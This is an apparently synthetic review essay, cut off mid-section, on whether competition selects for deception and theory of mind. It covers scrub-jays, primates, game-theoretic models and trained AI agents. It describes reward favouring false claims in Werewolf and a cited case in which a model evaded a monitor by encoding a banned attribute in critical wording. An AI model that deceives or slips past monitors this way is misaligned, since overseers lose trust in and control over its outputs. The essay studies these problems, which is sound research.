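# Does competition to predict other agents select for deception and theory of mind?

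## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Animals that compete for the same food or mates benefit from predicting what a rival will do next, and they may benefit more if the rival predicts them wrongly. Since the 1970s, biologists have argued that this competition helped produce deception and the ability to work out what other animals see and know. Researchers who train artificial agents against each other set up a similar competition, so the same question arises for those agents.

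The California scrub-jay is a standard case. These birds hide surplus food and return for it later, and a jay that watched the hiding can remember the spot and steal from it. With an onlooker present, a jay prefers to hide food in shade, behind a barrier or far from the other bird, according to *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays*. If it cannot block the view, it moves the food once the onlooker has left, and the thief then searches the old spot. It is much less clear whether the jay that hid the food represents what the thief saw or has simply learned to move food after hiding it with another bird present. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, describe a long dispute between these two explanations.

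### Social intellect and arms races

Before the 1980s, most accounts attributed intelligence to the demands of the physical world, such as finding food, noticing danger and making tools. Byrne's *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* traces a line of dissent from this view. In 1966, the primatologist Alison Jolly noted that the lemurs she studied were highly social but seemed inept with objects. She suggested that social life might produce intelligence, whereas others had assumed that intelligence produced complex societies.

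Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes can solve hard problems in laboratories when their lives in the wild seem easy. The gorillas that Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plentiful food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Humphrey proposed that the hard problems came from other members of the group. A social animal's partners react to what it does, so it must look ahead through possible moves and replies, as a chess player does. Because its opponents belong to the same breeding population, any heritable trait that helps an animal outwit them will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this a "ratchet" and expected it to stop when social calculation began to take up too much time.

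Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gathered these ideas in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its name. The name has misled some readers because, as Byrne points out, the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and alliances as much as deceit. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, distinguish three hypotheses under the label: that animals in complex societies have evolved cognitive adaptations to them, that social complexity selects for general intelligence, and that it selects for social cognition in particular. None of these is specifically about rivalry, so a finding that sociable species are cleverer could support all three without showing whether competition was the cause.

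In 1978, the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked the view that animals signal in order to share information. They argued that a signaller tries to make the receiver do something that benefits the signaller (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005, *The Evolution of Animal Communication*). In a 1984 chapter, Dawkins and Krebs added the receiver's side, which they called mind-reading. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, explains both ideas with two dogs. A dog that notices an opponent's bared teeth can predict an attack and flee in time. Once dogs respond this way, a weak dog can bare its teeth with no intention of attacking and frighten the other off. Selection then favours more sceptical receivers, and then more persuasive signallers. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs define the general process. An adaptation on one side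 changes the selection pressure on the other and produces a counter-adaptation. When this happens in both directions, the result may be runaway escalation.

"Mind-reading" is a metaphor here. The first dog needs only to associate bared teeth with bites. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, also held that manipulation can evolve without mind-reading. But they thought mind-reading was a common precondition, because a victim whose senses are tuned to a rival's cues can be manipulated through them.

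The manipulation account has a well-known flaw. Searcy and Nowicki observe that receivers would evolve to ignore signals that were of no use to them, and signallers would then have no reason to signal. Deception can last only where receivers still benefit on average from responding. In Noble's simulations, signalling evolved only when both parties gained from it, and arms races towards costlier signals did not start.

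### Three claims that can come apart

The question in the title combines three claims, that competition selects for better prediction of rivals, that it selects for deception, and that the prediction works by representing minds. Each can hold without the others. A predator may become better at anticipating which way its prey will turn without ever misleading anything, and better prediction by the targets of deception can make deception rarer, since bluffs stop working.

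Theory of mind is the capacity to represent what another agent sees, knows, believes or wants, and to use this to predict what it will do. Its simplest part is perspective-taking, or working out what another agent can perceive. Behaviour-reading is predicting from observable cues, such as gaze or distance, without representing mental states. Krebs and Dawkins's dog reads behaviour, but the scrub-jay could be doing that or using theory of mind.

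Deception needs a similar division. Functional deception is behaviour that selection or reward favours because it misleads others, whatever goes on inside the deceiver. Searcy and Nowicki consider a signal that receivers normally associate with some condition. They call the signal deceptive when the condition is false, a receiver responds in a way that would be appropriate if it were true, and the response benefits the signaller. Requiring a benefit separates deception from error. Hopper and colleagues cite the example of low-ranking wild capuchin monkeys, which gain access to food by giving alarm calls that scatter their group mates. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) applies a similar definition to AI systems, also without making any claim about intention.

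Strategic deception is misleading behaviour that depends on a model of what the target knows or believes. A poker bluff is the usual example. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that a player with different beliefs about the opponent would act differently. They contrast this with a stick insect, which misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. They also contrast it with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have a view about what its owner believes, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a conditioned habit is the better explanation.

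Smith and colleagues also give an example of competitive training that produces deception without theory of mind. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training makes the first network very good at fooling the second. It does this the way the stick insect fools a bird, through past adaptation rather than a decision made at the time.

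Concealment means withholding information from a rival rather than sending a false signal. Biologists disagree about whether it counts as deception. Searcy and Nowicki doubt that it does when neither side expects cooperation, while d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, include it in their definition. They filmed wild mice near Warsaw at feeding boxes that each had a single entrance tube. In 21 of 143 encounters involving black-striped mice, a mouse of that species dodged a pursuer. Typically it hid beside the entrance, kept still while the other mouse came in, and slipped out behind its back. d'Isa and colleagues think this suggests intentional deception, but a rule such as "leave when the other mouse faces away" might produce much the same behavior.

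Recursion depth, the last term to define, is the number of nested steps in modelling others, as in "I think that you think that I think". Much of the work on language models measures it in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which a secret minority must avoid being identified by the majority. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) graded the lessons that models wrote for themselves after each game. It counted a bare instruction as first order, a reference to how others saw the player as second order, and a contrast between the views of two factions as third order. These grades describe what a model wrote, which may differ from the computation behind its moves. The secret in these games is also fixed at the start, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) notes, whereas a jay can move its hidden food.

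### How artificial agents learn to compete

Most of the agents in question are neural networks. A network has a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn an input such as a game position or a conversation into probabilities over possible actions. In reinforcement learning the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then changes the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. In a simple version, the change in the weights θ after one action is

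Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

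Suppose an agent playing a werewolf wins 60% of the games in which it falsely claims to be a villager and 40% of those in which it stays quiet. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the baseline is 0.5, the false claim averages 0.1 above the baseline and silence averages 0.1 below it, so training makes the false claim more common. The calculation doesn't include whether the claim is true, because the agent is trained on an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on who won.

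In self-play, an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponents improve as the agent does, so a trick that beat last week's version may fail against this week's. Self-play is the training method closest to an arms race within a single species. However, an agent can become expert at exploiting its own habits and still play badly against unfamiliar opponents. Researchers check for this by testing the agent on a held-out opponent or game, one it never met in training.

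Language models have already had extensive training before they play such games. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of human text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower task, using either example answers or reinforcement learning. When the task is a game, the model's actions are the words it produces, and the reward often comes only at the end. A win then reinforces everything the model wrote during the game, including statements that had no effect on the result.

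Training resembles natural selection. If a share p of a population carries a variant with fitness f, and mean fitness is f̄, that share changes over one generation by p(f − f̄)/f̄. The change depends on the difference between the variant's fitness and the average, as it depends on R − b in training. Variation comes from mutation in natural selection and from random choice among actions in training. In both processes, variants or actions that do better than average become more common.

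Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that ordinary gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution in an asexual population once one adds random noise of a particular form, which plays the part of genetic drift. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries earlier updates forward. Everyday training therefore departs from Darwinian dynamics in its noise and, with Adam, its momentum. Using gradients is not in itself a departure, because although mutation is blind and a training algorithm calculates which way to move, a standard equation of quantitative genetics already has the average traits of a population climbing the gradient of fitness.

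A larger difference is that a designer chooses what a network's reward measures, whereas no one chose what counts as fitness for a jay. The designer can also penalise lying or stop the training, and researchers disagree about how closely this kind of selection resembles natural selection. But the designer's control is imperfect. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the lending decisions. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model got round the monitor by describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Because the task was so narrow, Smith and colleagues suspect that the model did this by reflex rather than by planning, but they consider the question open.

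Unlike animals and evolved robots, language models are pretrained on human text, which is full of lies, bluffs and advice on how to get away with them, and includes discussions of Werewolf. A robot controller that starts from random weights must develop deception from scratch, whereas a language model may already be able to deceive and only need to do it more often. If lying increases after competitive fine-tuning, the competition may have drawn out an existing skill rather than created a new one. The game also assigns the werewolf role, and Smith and colleagues ask whether a model told to play a deceptive character is deceiving anyone or just following instructions.

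### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model can establish whether competition could favour deception under stated assumptions and payoffs, and in Noble's simulations it could not. But a model cannot show that any real population met those conditions.

Experiments on living animals can help identify the mechanism behind a behaviour, but a correct response is rarely enough to do so. Abdai and Miklósi discuss a test in which a dog must choose between the cues of two people, only one of whom saw where an experimenter hid the food. Dogs follow the informed person in roughly 65–75% of choices. When researchers gave the task to human volunteers, some reasoned about what each person had seen or known, while others relied on cues such as a turned head. If people can pass the test by reading behaviour, dogs can too. A useful experiment therefore has to hold the visible cues constant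 and vary what the rival could have seen.

Comparisons across species cover evolutionary time, which no experiment can do, but they yield only correlations. Species that live in larger groups also differ in diet, home range and hours of activity, and any of these might be the cause of a difference in cognition.

Experimenters can record a neural network's whole training history and rerun it with one thing changed, which they cannot do with an animal's life. Abdai and Miklósi complain that nobody knows what experience a bird needs before it can take another's perspective, and they recommend building artificial agents for comparison. Watching a finished language model play Werewolf shows only what the model already does. A training study can show that competition caused a change if it has a control, ideally a copy of the same starting model that trains for as long on similar material without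 a rival to beat. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of more practice at the game.

Researchers can also look for deception in a network's internal activity. They use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as "this statement is false", from that activity. Deception probes are often scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1.0 is perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank honest examples above deceptive ones. The score is only as reliable as the labels on the examples. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples that they can confidently call strategic deception, and that getting them requires changing what a model believes about its situation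 and checking whether the misleading behaviour changes too.

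## What the mathematical models predict

A simple form of poker shows how competition can favour deception even when no player represents what another is thinking. It is harder to show that competition favours representing other minds, because a player who works out the right move earns no more than one who makes it by habit.

### Bluffing without a theory of mind

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised the game in 1950. It uses three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and take a card, which they keep hidden. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means passing. If the first player bets, the second can either fold and lose the pot or call by adding a chip, and after a call the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second can also check, and the higher card wins. The second player can instead bet, and the first must then call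 or fold.

A Jack loses every showdown, so a bet with a Jack can win only if the other player folds a better card. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the first player bets a Jack with probability a, bets a King with probability 3a and never bets a Queen. *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (2020) gives the range of a as 0 to 1/3.

Suppose the second player holds the Queen and sees a bet. The first player is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King but bets the King three times as often, so the chance of a bluff is a/(a + 3a), or one in four. Calling costs 1 chip and wins the 3 chips already in the pot if the bet is a bluff. Compared with folding, calling gains on average

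¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0

The second player therefore does equally well by calling or folding with a Queen. If the first player bluffed more often, the second should always call, and the bluffs would lose. If the first player bluffed less often, the second should always fold, and betting with the King would win nothing extra.

A player with the Jack faces a similar balance. Let y be the probability that the second player calls with a Queen. A bluff loses 2 chips if the second player has the King. If the second player has the Queen, it loses 2 chips with probability y and wins 1 chip otherwise. The average result is

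½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3y) = −1 + (1 − 3y)/2

Checking with the Jack loses 1 chip, so bluffing is better than checking if y is below one third and worse if y is above it. In equilibrium y is one third, as *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) sets out.

This calculation does not refer to beliefs. A learner that repeats whatever has won will bluff more while opponents fold too often and less once they start to call, and selection would change inherited bluffing rates in the same way. The bluff still meets Searcy and Nowicki's definition of a deceptive signal, because a bet usually means a King and a player who folds a Queen to a Jack has responded in a way that benefits the bluffer. The deception can last because three bets in four are made with a King.

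The first player could also choose never to bluff, since it loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whatever the value of a. But the second player must bet a Jack one third of the time after a check, so every equilibrium of the game includes some bluffing.

Bluffing depends on the card staying hidden. *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* advises the first player never to bluff with a Jack (a = 0) against an opponent who might be cheating, because an opponent who has seen the Jack will always call.

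A player can also gain by predicting an opponent who departs from equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a neural network to play Kuhn poker with a full record of its earlier hands against the same opponent. Against weak opponents, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard stake) per hand, while a network trained without the record and only against strong versions of itself won about 0.03. Part of this gap comes from the difference in training opponents, but hiding the record from the first network after training roughly halved its winnings. The record consists of bets and cards, so the gain requires only behaviour-reading.

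### When it pays to track what a rival can see

A jay that hides food has a related problem, because protecting the food is worthwhile only if a rival is watching. The following illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, compares two rules. Under rule A, the jay protects its food whenever it can see a rival. Under rule B, it protects its food whenever a rival can see the hiding place, which requires some form of perspective-taking or a very good substitute for it.

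Protecting food reduces the hider's gain by c, and we assume for simplicity that it always works. Unprotected food of value v is stolen with probability p if a rival saw it being hidden. The rules then differ in only two kinds of situation.

| Occasion | Rule A | Rule B | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible rival that can see | protects | protects | 0 |
| Visible rival that cannot see | protects | does not protect | c |
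| Unseen rival that can see | does not protect | protects | pv − c |
| No rival visible or able to see | does not protect | does not protect | 0 |

Let q be the share of occasions with a visible rival that cannot see, such as one behind a screen. Let r be the share with an unseen rival that can, such as one watching through a gap. If the machinery for rule B costs k per cache, B's average advantage is

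qc + r(pv − c) − k

With v = 10, p = 0.5, c = 1, q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, rule B saves 0.2 by not protecting food unnecessarily and gains 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 by preventing thefts that rule A misses. Its advantage is 0.6 − k, where k is the burden of the machinery, so selection favours it if k is less than 0.6. Unseen rivals are half as common as screened ones but contribute twice as much to the advantage, because a theft does more harm than a wasted precaution.

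If q and r are both zero, the advantage is −k. Every visible rival can see and every rival that can see is visible, so visibility is a perfect cue and rule B brings no benefit to offset k. Competition can be just as fierce, since p and v have not changed. The advantage of rule B therefore depends on how often an agent sees a rival without being seen by it, or is seen by a rival without seeing it.

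The formula does not specify how rule B works. A bird could gain the same advantage by responding to a clear line between the food and another bird's eye, without representing what the other bird sees. Selection could favour a more elaborate mechanism only if that cue sometimes failed.

### Whether selection favours deeper prediction

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991; journal publication 1993), Stahl examined how much recursive reasoning evolution will support beyond perspective-taking. The model has a large population that plays one fixed game over many generations. Some players are "dumb" and always make the same move. Level-1 smart players know how the dumb ones behave and choose a move that could be a best reply. Level-2 players also anticipate level 1, and so on. Each type becomes more common if its payoff is above average and less common if it is below.

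Stahl asked whether evolution would produce the extremely intelligent players that game theory usually assumes, and found that it would not. If play in the population settles down, no level of smartness takes over and none dies out, because "being right is just as good as being smart", and a dumb player born making the best move does exactly as well as a smart player who deduces it. If maintaining smartness also reduces a player's payoff, and does so more at higher levels, the highest levels disappear.

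Stahl considered the objection that real players face many different games. A dumb player could inherit one move for each game and lose nothing. If each game has two moves, ten games allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of inherited moves, which a large population could easily contain. A hundred games allow about 10³⁰, too many for such a population. Stahl thought that dumb players might still get by if they sorted games into a few broad categories.

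Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reached the opposite result by adding a steady supply of new games. Their players take turns moving through a fixed tree of choices, with outcomes drawn at random from a growing set and placed at its end points. Each player knows its own payoff from every outcome but not the payoffs of others. In a new game, a naive player considers only its own payoffs, while a sophisticated player can also use what it has learned about others' preferences from watching their past choices.

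The sophisticated player has much less to learn. In the smallest version, two players have two options each, so the game tree has four end points. With 100 available outcomes, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible games. But those outcomes form only 4,950 pairs, and a player that knows which outcome its opponent prefers in each pair can predict the opponent's last move in all of those games.

The result depends on how fast new outcomes arrive. In Robalino and Robson's model, the number of plays between new outcomes grows as the number of outcomes raised to a power α. In the smallest version, if α is between 1 and 3, the sophisticated players learn almost every preference while the naive ones keep meeting unfamiliar games. Sophisticated players who use this knowledge to find the best move then take over the population, even if sophistication carries a small disadvantage. If α is below 1,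 outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn. If α is above 3, naive players have seen most games before and may do just as well, so even a small disadvantage from sophistication could favor them.

In this model, competition selects for better prediction but not for deception. The players meet random partners from a large population, so no individual can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. The model also does not show whether prediction requires a mind. Robalino and Robson write that both types of player could be "zombies", because only the mapping from past observations to moves affects the result.

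They apply the contrast to an example of deception. Vervet monkeys on the losing side of a fight sometimes give the alarm call for a leopard, which scatters both groups. As with the whining dog, the caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may just be repeating what once worked. The monkey's behavior should distinguish these explanations in a new situation where the old call would not help but another way of using the same fear would.

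#### Learning from repeated play

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, set learners of different recursion depth against each other. Each learner chooses between two options according to their expected payoffs, with a little random noise. The expected payoff of option i is

V(i) = p × U(i, 1) + (1 − p) × U(i, 0)

p is the probability that the opponent will choose option 1, and U(i, j) is the payoff if the learner chooses i and the opponent chooses j. The learners differ only in how they estimate p. A level-0 learner tracks how often the opponent has chosen each option. A level-1 learner assumes that the opponent is a level-0 learner and works out what that opponent expects. A level-2 learner must also infer from the opponent's moves whether it faces level 0 or level 1. Every learner assumes that its opponent is less sophisticated. All the learners use Bayesian inference,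 which makes the best use of the evidence given their assumptions.

Devaine and colleagues ran every pairing of learners from levels 0 to 4 for 512 rounds and repeated each pairing 500 times. In the competitive game, hide and seek, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Higher-level learners beat lower-level ones. Level 1 learners predicted level 0 learners very well, while level 0 learners were almost always wrong about what level 1 learners would do next. But each learner looked only for the best next move and did not plan to create a false belief, so the higher-level learners won through better prediction without strategic deception.

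The winnings shrank as the gap between two players' levels grew. A high-level learner has to estimate both its opponent's level and its hidden beliefs from the same few moves, and its predictions become less accurate as it considers more possibilities. Devaine and colleagues call this an "informational cost". It arises from inference itself and doesn't depend on any penalty for a larger brain.

They then let the levels reproduce in proportion to their winnings. In pure hide and seek, levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 died out in that order, and the deepest level allowed took over completely. The informational demands of deeper levels therefore did not stop the escalation.

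Cooperation stopped the rise to higher levels. In the cooperative game, two players gain by making the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. The population settled at about one third level 1 and two thirds level 2. A level-1 player benefits because a more sophisticated partner adapts to it, and going beyond level 2 brings no further gain. When the population played a mixture of the two games, a large enough share of cooperation kept most players below level 4, and the share needed was smaller when the games were longer.

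#### Reasoning with errors

In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) found a limit in the Centipede Game, which mixes competition with a shared interest in waiting. Two players take turns deciding whether to take 80% of a pot, leaving 20% for the other player, or pass, which doubles the pot. In the four-step version, if the first player takes immediately, they get 0.4 and the second player gets 0.1. If nobody takes, the first player gets 6.4 and the second gets 1.6.

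Both players would do better by waiting, but at the last step the second player gets 3.2 by taking and only 1.6 by passing. A first player who foresees this will take at step 3, a second player who foresees that will take at step 2, and so on back to the start. In experiments, most people take between a third and two thirds of the way through.

Each player in the model inherits an initial belief about when people take and a number of reasoning steps. A player who believes people take at step 3 and doesn't reason further takes at step 3. With one step of reasoning, the player expects the opponent to take at step 3 and therefore takes at step 2. With two steps, the player takes at step 1. Lenaerts and colleagues let each reasoning step go wrong with a fixed probability, which moves the conclusion one step earlier or later.

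In a simulated population of 500, two steps of reasoning became most common and more than three steps became rare, although the model put no penalty on reasoning. The successful players were also optimists who began by expecting others to wait longer than anyone really did. Reasoning then moved their own choice back to taking near the middle of the game. This combination succeeded only when there were errors. In a direct contest between players who take at once without reasoning and optimists with three steps, the players who didn't reason always won at error rates of 6% or less, and selection favoured the optimists above 12%.

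The peak at two steps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate, 19%, and the strength of selection to fit human experiments. They also chose the reasoning rule that fitted best, under which a player keeps its earlier conclusion if taking sooner would not raise its payoff. Two alternative rules favoured no reasoning or a single step. However, Mohlin's (2009) model of unfamiliar games also leads to a mixture of relatively unsophisticated players.

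Lenaerts and colleagues also tried a Centipede Game in which the pot stays the same size, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Players with little or no reasoning and low expectations did best, and they took as early as possible. Pure competition removed the advantage of deeper reasoning in this game, whereas it drove reasoning to its maximum depth in Devaine and colleagues' model.

### How modelling the receiver produces deception

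In the models of recursion depth above, players predict each other but do not try to change what the other believes. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a buyer who can influence a seller's beliefs. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, for a payoff equal to the fruit's value minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but does not know how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer purchases one fruit. The two fruits' values add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

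The simplest buyer treats the two rounds separately. If the apple is 8 steps away and the orange 2, it will normally walk to the apple only if the apple is worth more than 8 to it. A trusting seller reasons backwards from the choice a to the buyer's values r, using Bayes' rule:

P(r | a) ∝ P(a | r) × P(r)

P(r) is the seller's belief about the buyer's values before seeing its choice, and P(a | r) is the probability that the simple buyer with those values would make that choice. After seeing the buyer walk 8 steps for an apple, the seller can safely charge just under 8.

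A strategic buyer simulates this inference before it moves. For each fruit, it adds the payoff from choosing that fruit first to the payoff it expects after the seller has drawn a conclusion from that choice. It then chooses the fruit with the larger total. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth nothing to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 10. Without the random noise in Alon and colleagues' model, the sums are as follows.

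- If the buyer takes the orange, it gains 10 − 9 = 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges about 9, so the buyer gains about 1 more when it purchases one. The total is about 2.
- If the buyer takes the apple, it loses 1. The seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1, and prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer then purchases the orange and gains about 5. The total is about 4.

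The buyer gives up 2 at the start to save about 4 on the price. In the simulations, the strategic buyer always took a fruit that was very close, whichever fruit it preferred. It distorted its choice less when the options were less one-sided. With the apple 7 steps away, it chose the apple only if the apple was worth at least about 7.5, which led the seller to underestimate how much it liked apples.

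A sceptical seller uses the same rule but replaces the simple buyer's choice probabilities with the strategic buyer's. If the strategic buyer takes a nearby apple whatever its values are, P(a | r) is the same for every r, so the seller's beliefs don't change and it sets equal prices. The seller still updates its beliefs when the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, because the walk is too long to be worth making just to mislead the seller. Searcy and Nowicki's point about useless signals therefore applies to only some of the buyer's choices.

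A still deeper buyer, which models the sceptical seller, gains little. It can only attempt small distortions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise acts much like the strategic buyer. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefits of deeper modelling level off in settings like this one. Each added level also multiplies the number of planning problems. Scepticism can also hurt a seller who meets an honest buyer, because the seller disregards good information.

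#### Measuring concealment and deception

Alon and colleagues use information theory to separate what the buyer hides from what the seller wrongly believes. Their measure of hiding is the mutual information between the buyer's values and its choice, which is the average of

log₂ [P(a | r) / P(a)]

over all values and choices. It is zero if the choice reveals nothing about the values. In the example with the apple 1 step away, a simple buyer without noise takes the apple whenever it is worth more than 1. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, this happens 90% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.47 bits. The strategic buyer always takes the apple, so the figure falls to zero.

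To measure scepticism, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to calculate how far the seller's beliefs move after a choice. It averages log₂ [P(r | a) / P(r)] over the seller's new beliefs. In the same example, a trusting seller's beliefs move by 0.15 bits when the buyer takes the apple and by 3.3 bits when the buyer takes the orange. A sceptical seller's beliefs do not move when the buyer takes the apple.

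When a strategic buyer meets a trusting seller, the buyer's choice of the apple contains no information, but the seller still updates by 0.15 bits. This update shows that the seller has formed a false impression, whereas low mutual information alone shows only concealment. Alon and colleagues measure the seller's error more directly, using the divergence between the buyer's actual choice probabilities and those the seller assumes. This divergence was large for the trusting seller and much smaller for the sceptical one.

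The buyers and sellers receive no reward for deceiving or being sceptical. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind does not produce deception on its own. It leads to deception here because the buyer wants low prices and the seller wants high ones. But they assign each player its level of theory of mind, so the model does not show that competition would produce a buyer able to reason in this way. A buyer that met the same trusting seller many times could also learn by trial and error that taking the nearer fruit leads to lower prices.

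#### When deceivers can invade

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model how preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each individual has a set of preferences and a cognitive level, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two individuals of different levels meet, the one with the higher level has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it knows its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about the deceiver's intended move. If it fails, both know each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

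In Heller and Mohlin's model, the only stable outcome of most games is the one that gives the players the largest total payoff. If a game also offers a way to punish an opponent, this outcome is stable if and only if a player would gain less by deviating from it than the "effective cost of deception". They define this as the smallest ratio, across the higher cognitive levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving an opponent of the lowest level.

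Suppose that two cooperators get 3 each and that someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5, a gain of 2. If a higher level lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and lets it deceive one naive opponent in five, the agent gives up 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 per successful deception. That is more than the gain of 2, so deceivers cannot invade. If the agent deceives half of its naive opponents, it gives up only 1 per successful deception, and cooperation is no longer stable. The potential victims are cooperators, as in McNally and Jackson's model of deception.

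In purely competitive games, by contrast, deceivers and their victims can coexist indefinitely. For rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin constructed a stable population with several cognitive levels. The higher levels beat the lower ones, but the fitness they gain by winning only just offsets the fitness they lose to their extra cognition.

### Why the models disagree

The models' predictions differ most for pure competition. It drove players to the deepest reasoning available in Devaine and colleagues' game of hide and seek, but favoured almost no reasoning in the Centipede Game with a fixed pot. The most likely cause is that a fixed habit can replace reasoning in the fixed-pot game but not in hide and seek. In the fixed-pot game, each further step of reasoning leads a player to take earlier, so a player born to take at once makes the same move as the best reasoners. In hide and seek,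 no hiding place is best in itself, and an opponent can exploit any habit.

Another difference is that Devaine and colleagues assume players learn as well as the evidence allows. Lenaerts and colleagues argue that Devaine and colleagues' results, which seem to contradict Stahl's, depend strongly on this assumption. It may partly explain why the results differ, but the length of the game matters too. In Devaine and colleagues' model, level 0 can survive if players meet for a single round. When the model also included players that simply repeat rewarded choices, those players could survive in games of up to eight rounds but not in longer ones. The Bayesian players learn equally well from the evidence in short games, so ideal learning gives deeper reasoning no advantage until players have seen enough behaviour to learn from.

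The models also differ in whether deeper reasoning carries a fitness penalty. Devaine and colleagues deliberately left out such a penalty to show that depth could be limited without one. But their competitive result is fragile if a penalty exists. Once only the deepest players remain in hide and seek, they win nothing from each other on average, and a player who chose by tossing a coin would do equally well. With even a small penalty for reasoning, the coin-tosser would do better. Deeper reasoning is an advantage only while there are shallower players to exploit, which is why different levels of reasoning can coexist in Heller and Mohlin's model of rock-paper-scissors, where higher levels carry a penalty, without one taking over.

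The models of deception are limited by their assumptions. Heller and Mohlin use a single number for the ability to deceive and the ability to avoid being deceived, so their model assumes that the two evolve together. Alon and colleagues compare a buyer that plans its deception with one that never deceives, but not with one that deceives by habit. Kuhn poker suggests that habitual deception is enough if the game never changes. Robalino and Robson's result suggests that it would fail if new situations kept arriving at a moderate rate, but their players have no reason to deceive. A direct test would need to put habitual and strategic deceivers in the same population and vary how often they face new situations.

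## Experiments on birds and apes that compete over food

In the calculation about hidden food, tracking what a rival can see was useful only if a visible rival's view was sometimes blocked, or if an unseen rival could look in. Researchers have tried for about 25 years to create these two situations for birds of the crow family and primates that compete over food.

### Scrub-jays that move their food

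The best-known experiment on scrub-jays suggested that a jay's own past as a thief matters, though it created neither situation. Emery and Clayton published the work in 2001 and look back on it in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (2016). Each jay had 15 minutes to hide wax worms in a tray of sand while another jay sat in the next cage, either with a clear view or behind a towel. Three hours later the first jay got its tray back, along with an empty new one, and had ten minutes alone with both. It could eat the worms it found, leave them or hide them again elsewhere.

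An earlier experiment had given the 21 jays different experiences of theft. Seven had watched another bird hide food and then stolen it. Seven had stolen food after hearing, but not seeing, another bird hide it, and seven had watched but never had a chance to steal. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that each group hid again.

| Earlier experience | After hiding in front of an onlooker | After hiding in private |
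|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole (tested in California) | 44% | 6% |
| Watched and stole (same birds, retested in Cambridge) | 28% | 8% |
| Stole without watching | 44% | 9% |
| Watched without stealing | 10% | 6% |

After an onlooker had watched them hide worms, jays that had stolen before put most of the worms they moved in new places. Jays that had never stolen showed only a small difference, which could easily be chance. Emery and Clayton interpret this as "experience projection", meaning that a jay remembers what it did as a thief and expects an onlooker to do the same.

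A further test checked whether jays hide food again simply because a recent onlooker has made them restless. Jays that had watched other jays hide food and then stolen it filled two trays in quick succession, one in front of an onlooker and one in private. When they later got both trays back at once, they re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4% of those from the private tray. They had evidently remembered which tray the onlooker had seen them fill.

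The claim about thieves is less secure, because it depends on the absence of an effect in seven birds. Emery and Clayton tested each group separately, and a clear effect in one group but not in another does not establish that the two groups differ. The onlooker also had a clear view whenever it was visible, so a jay could have done equally well by responding only to the sight of another bird.

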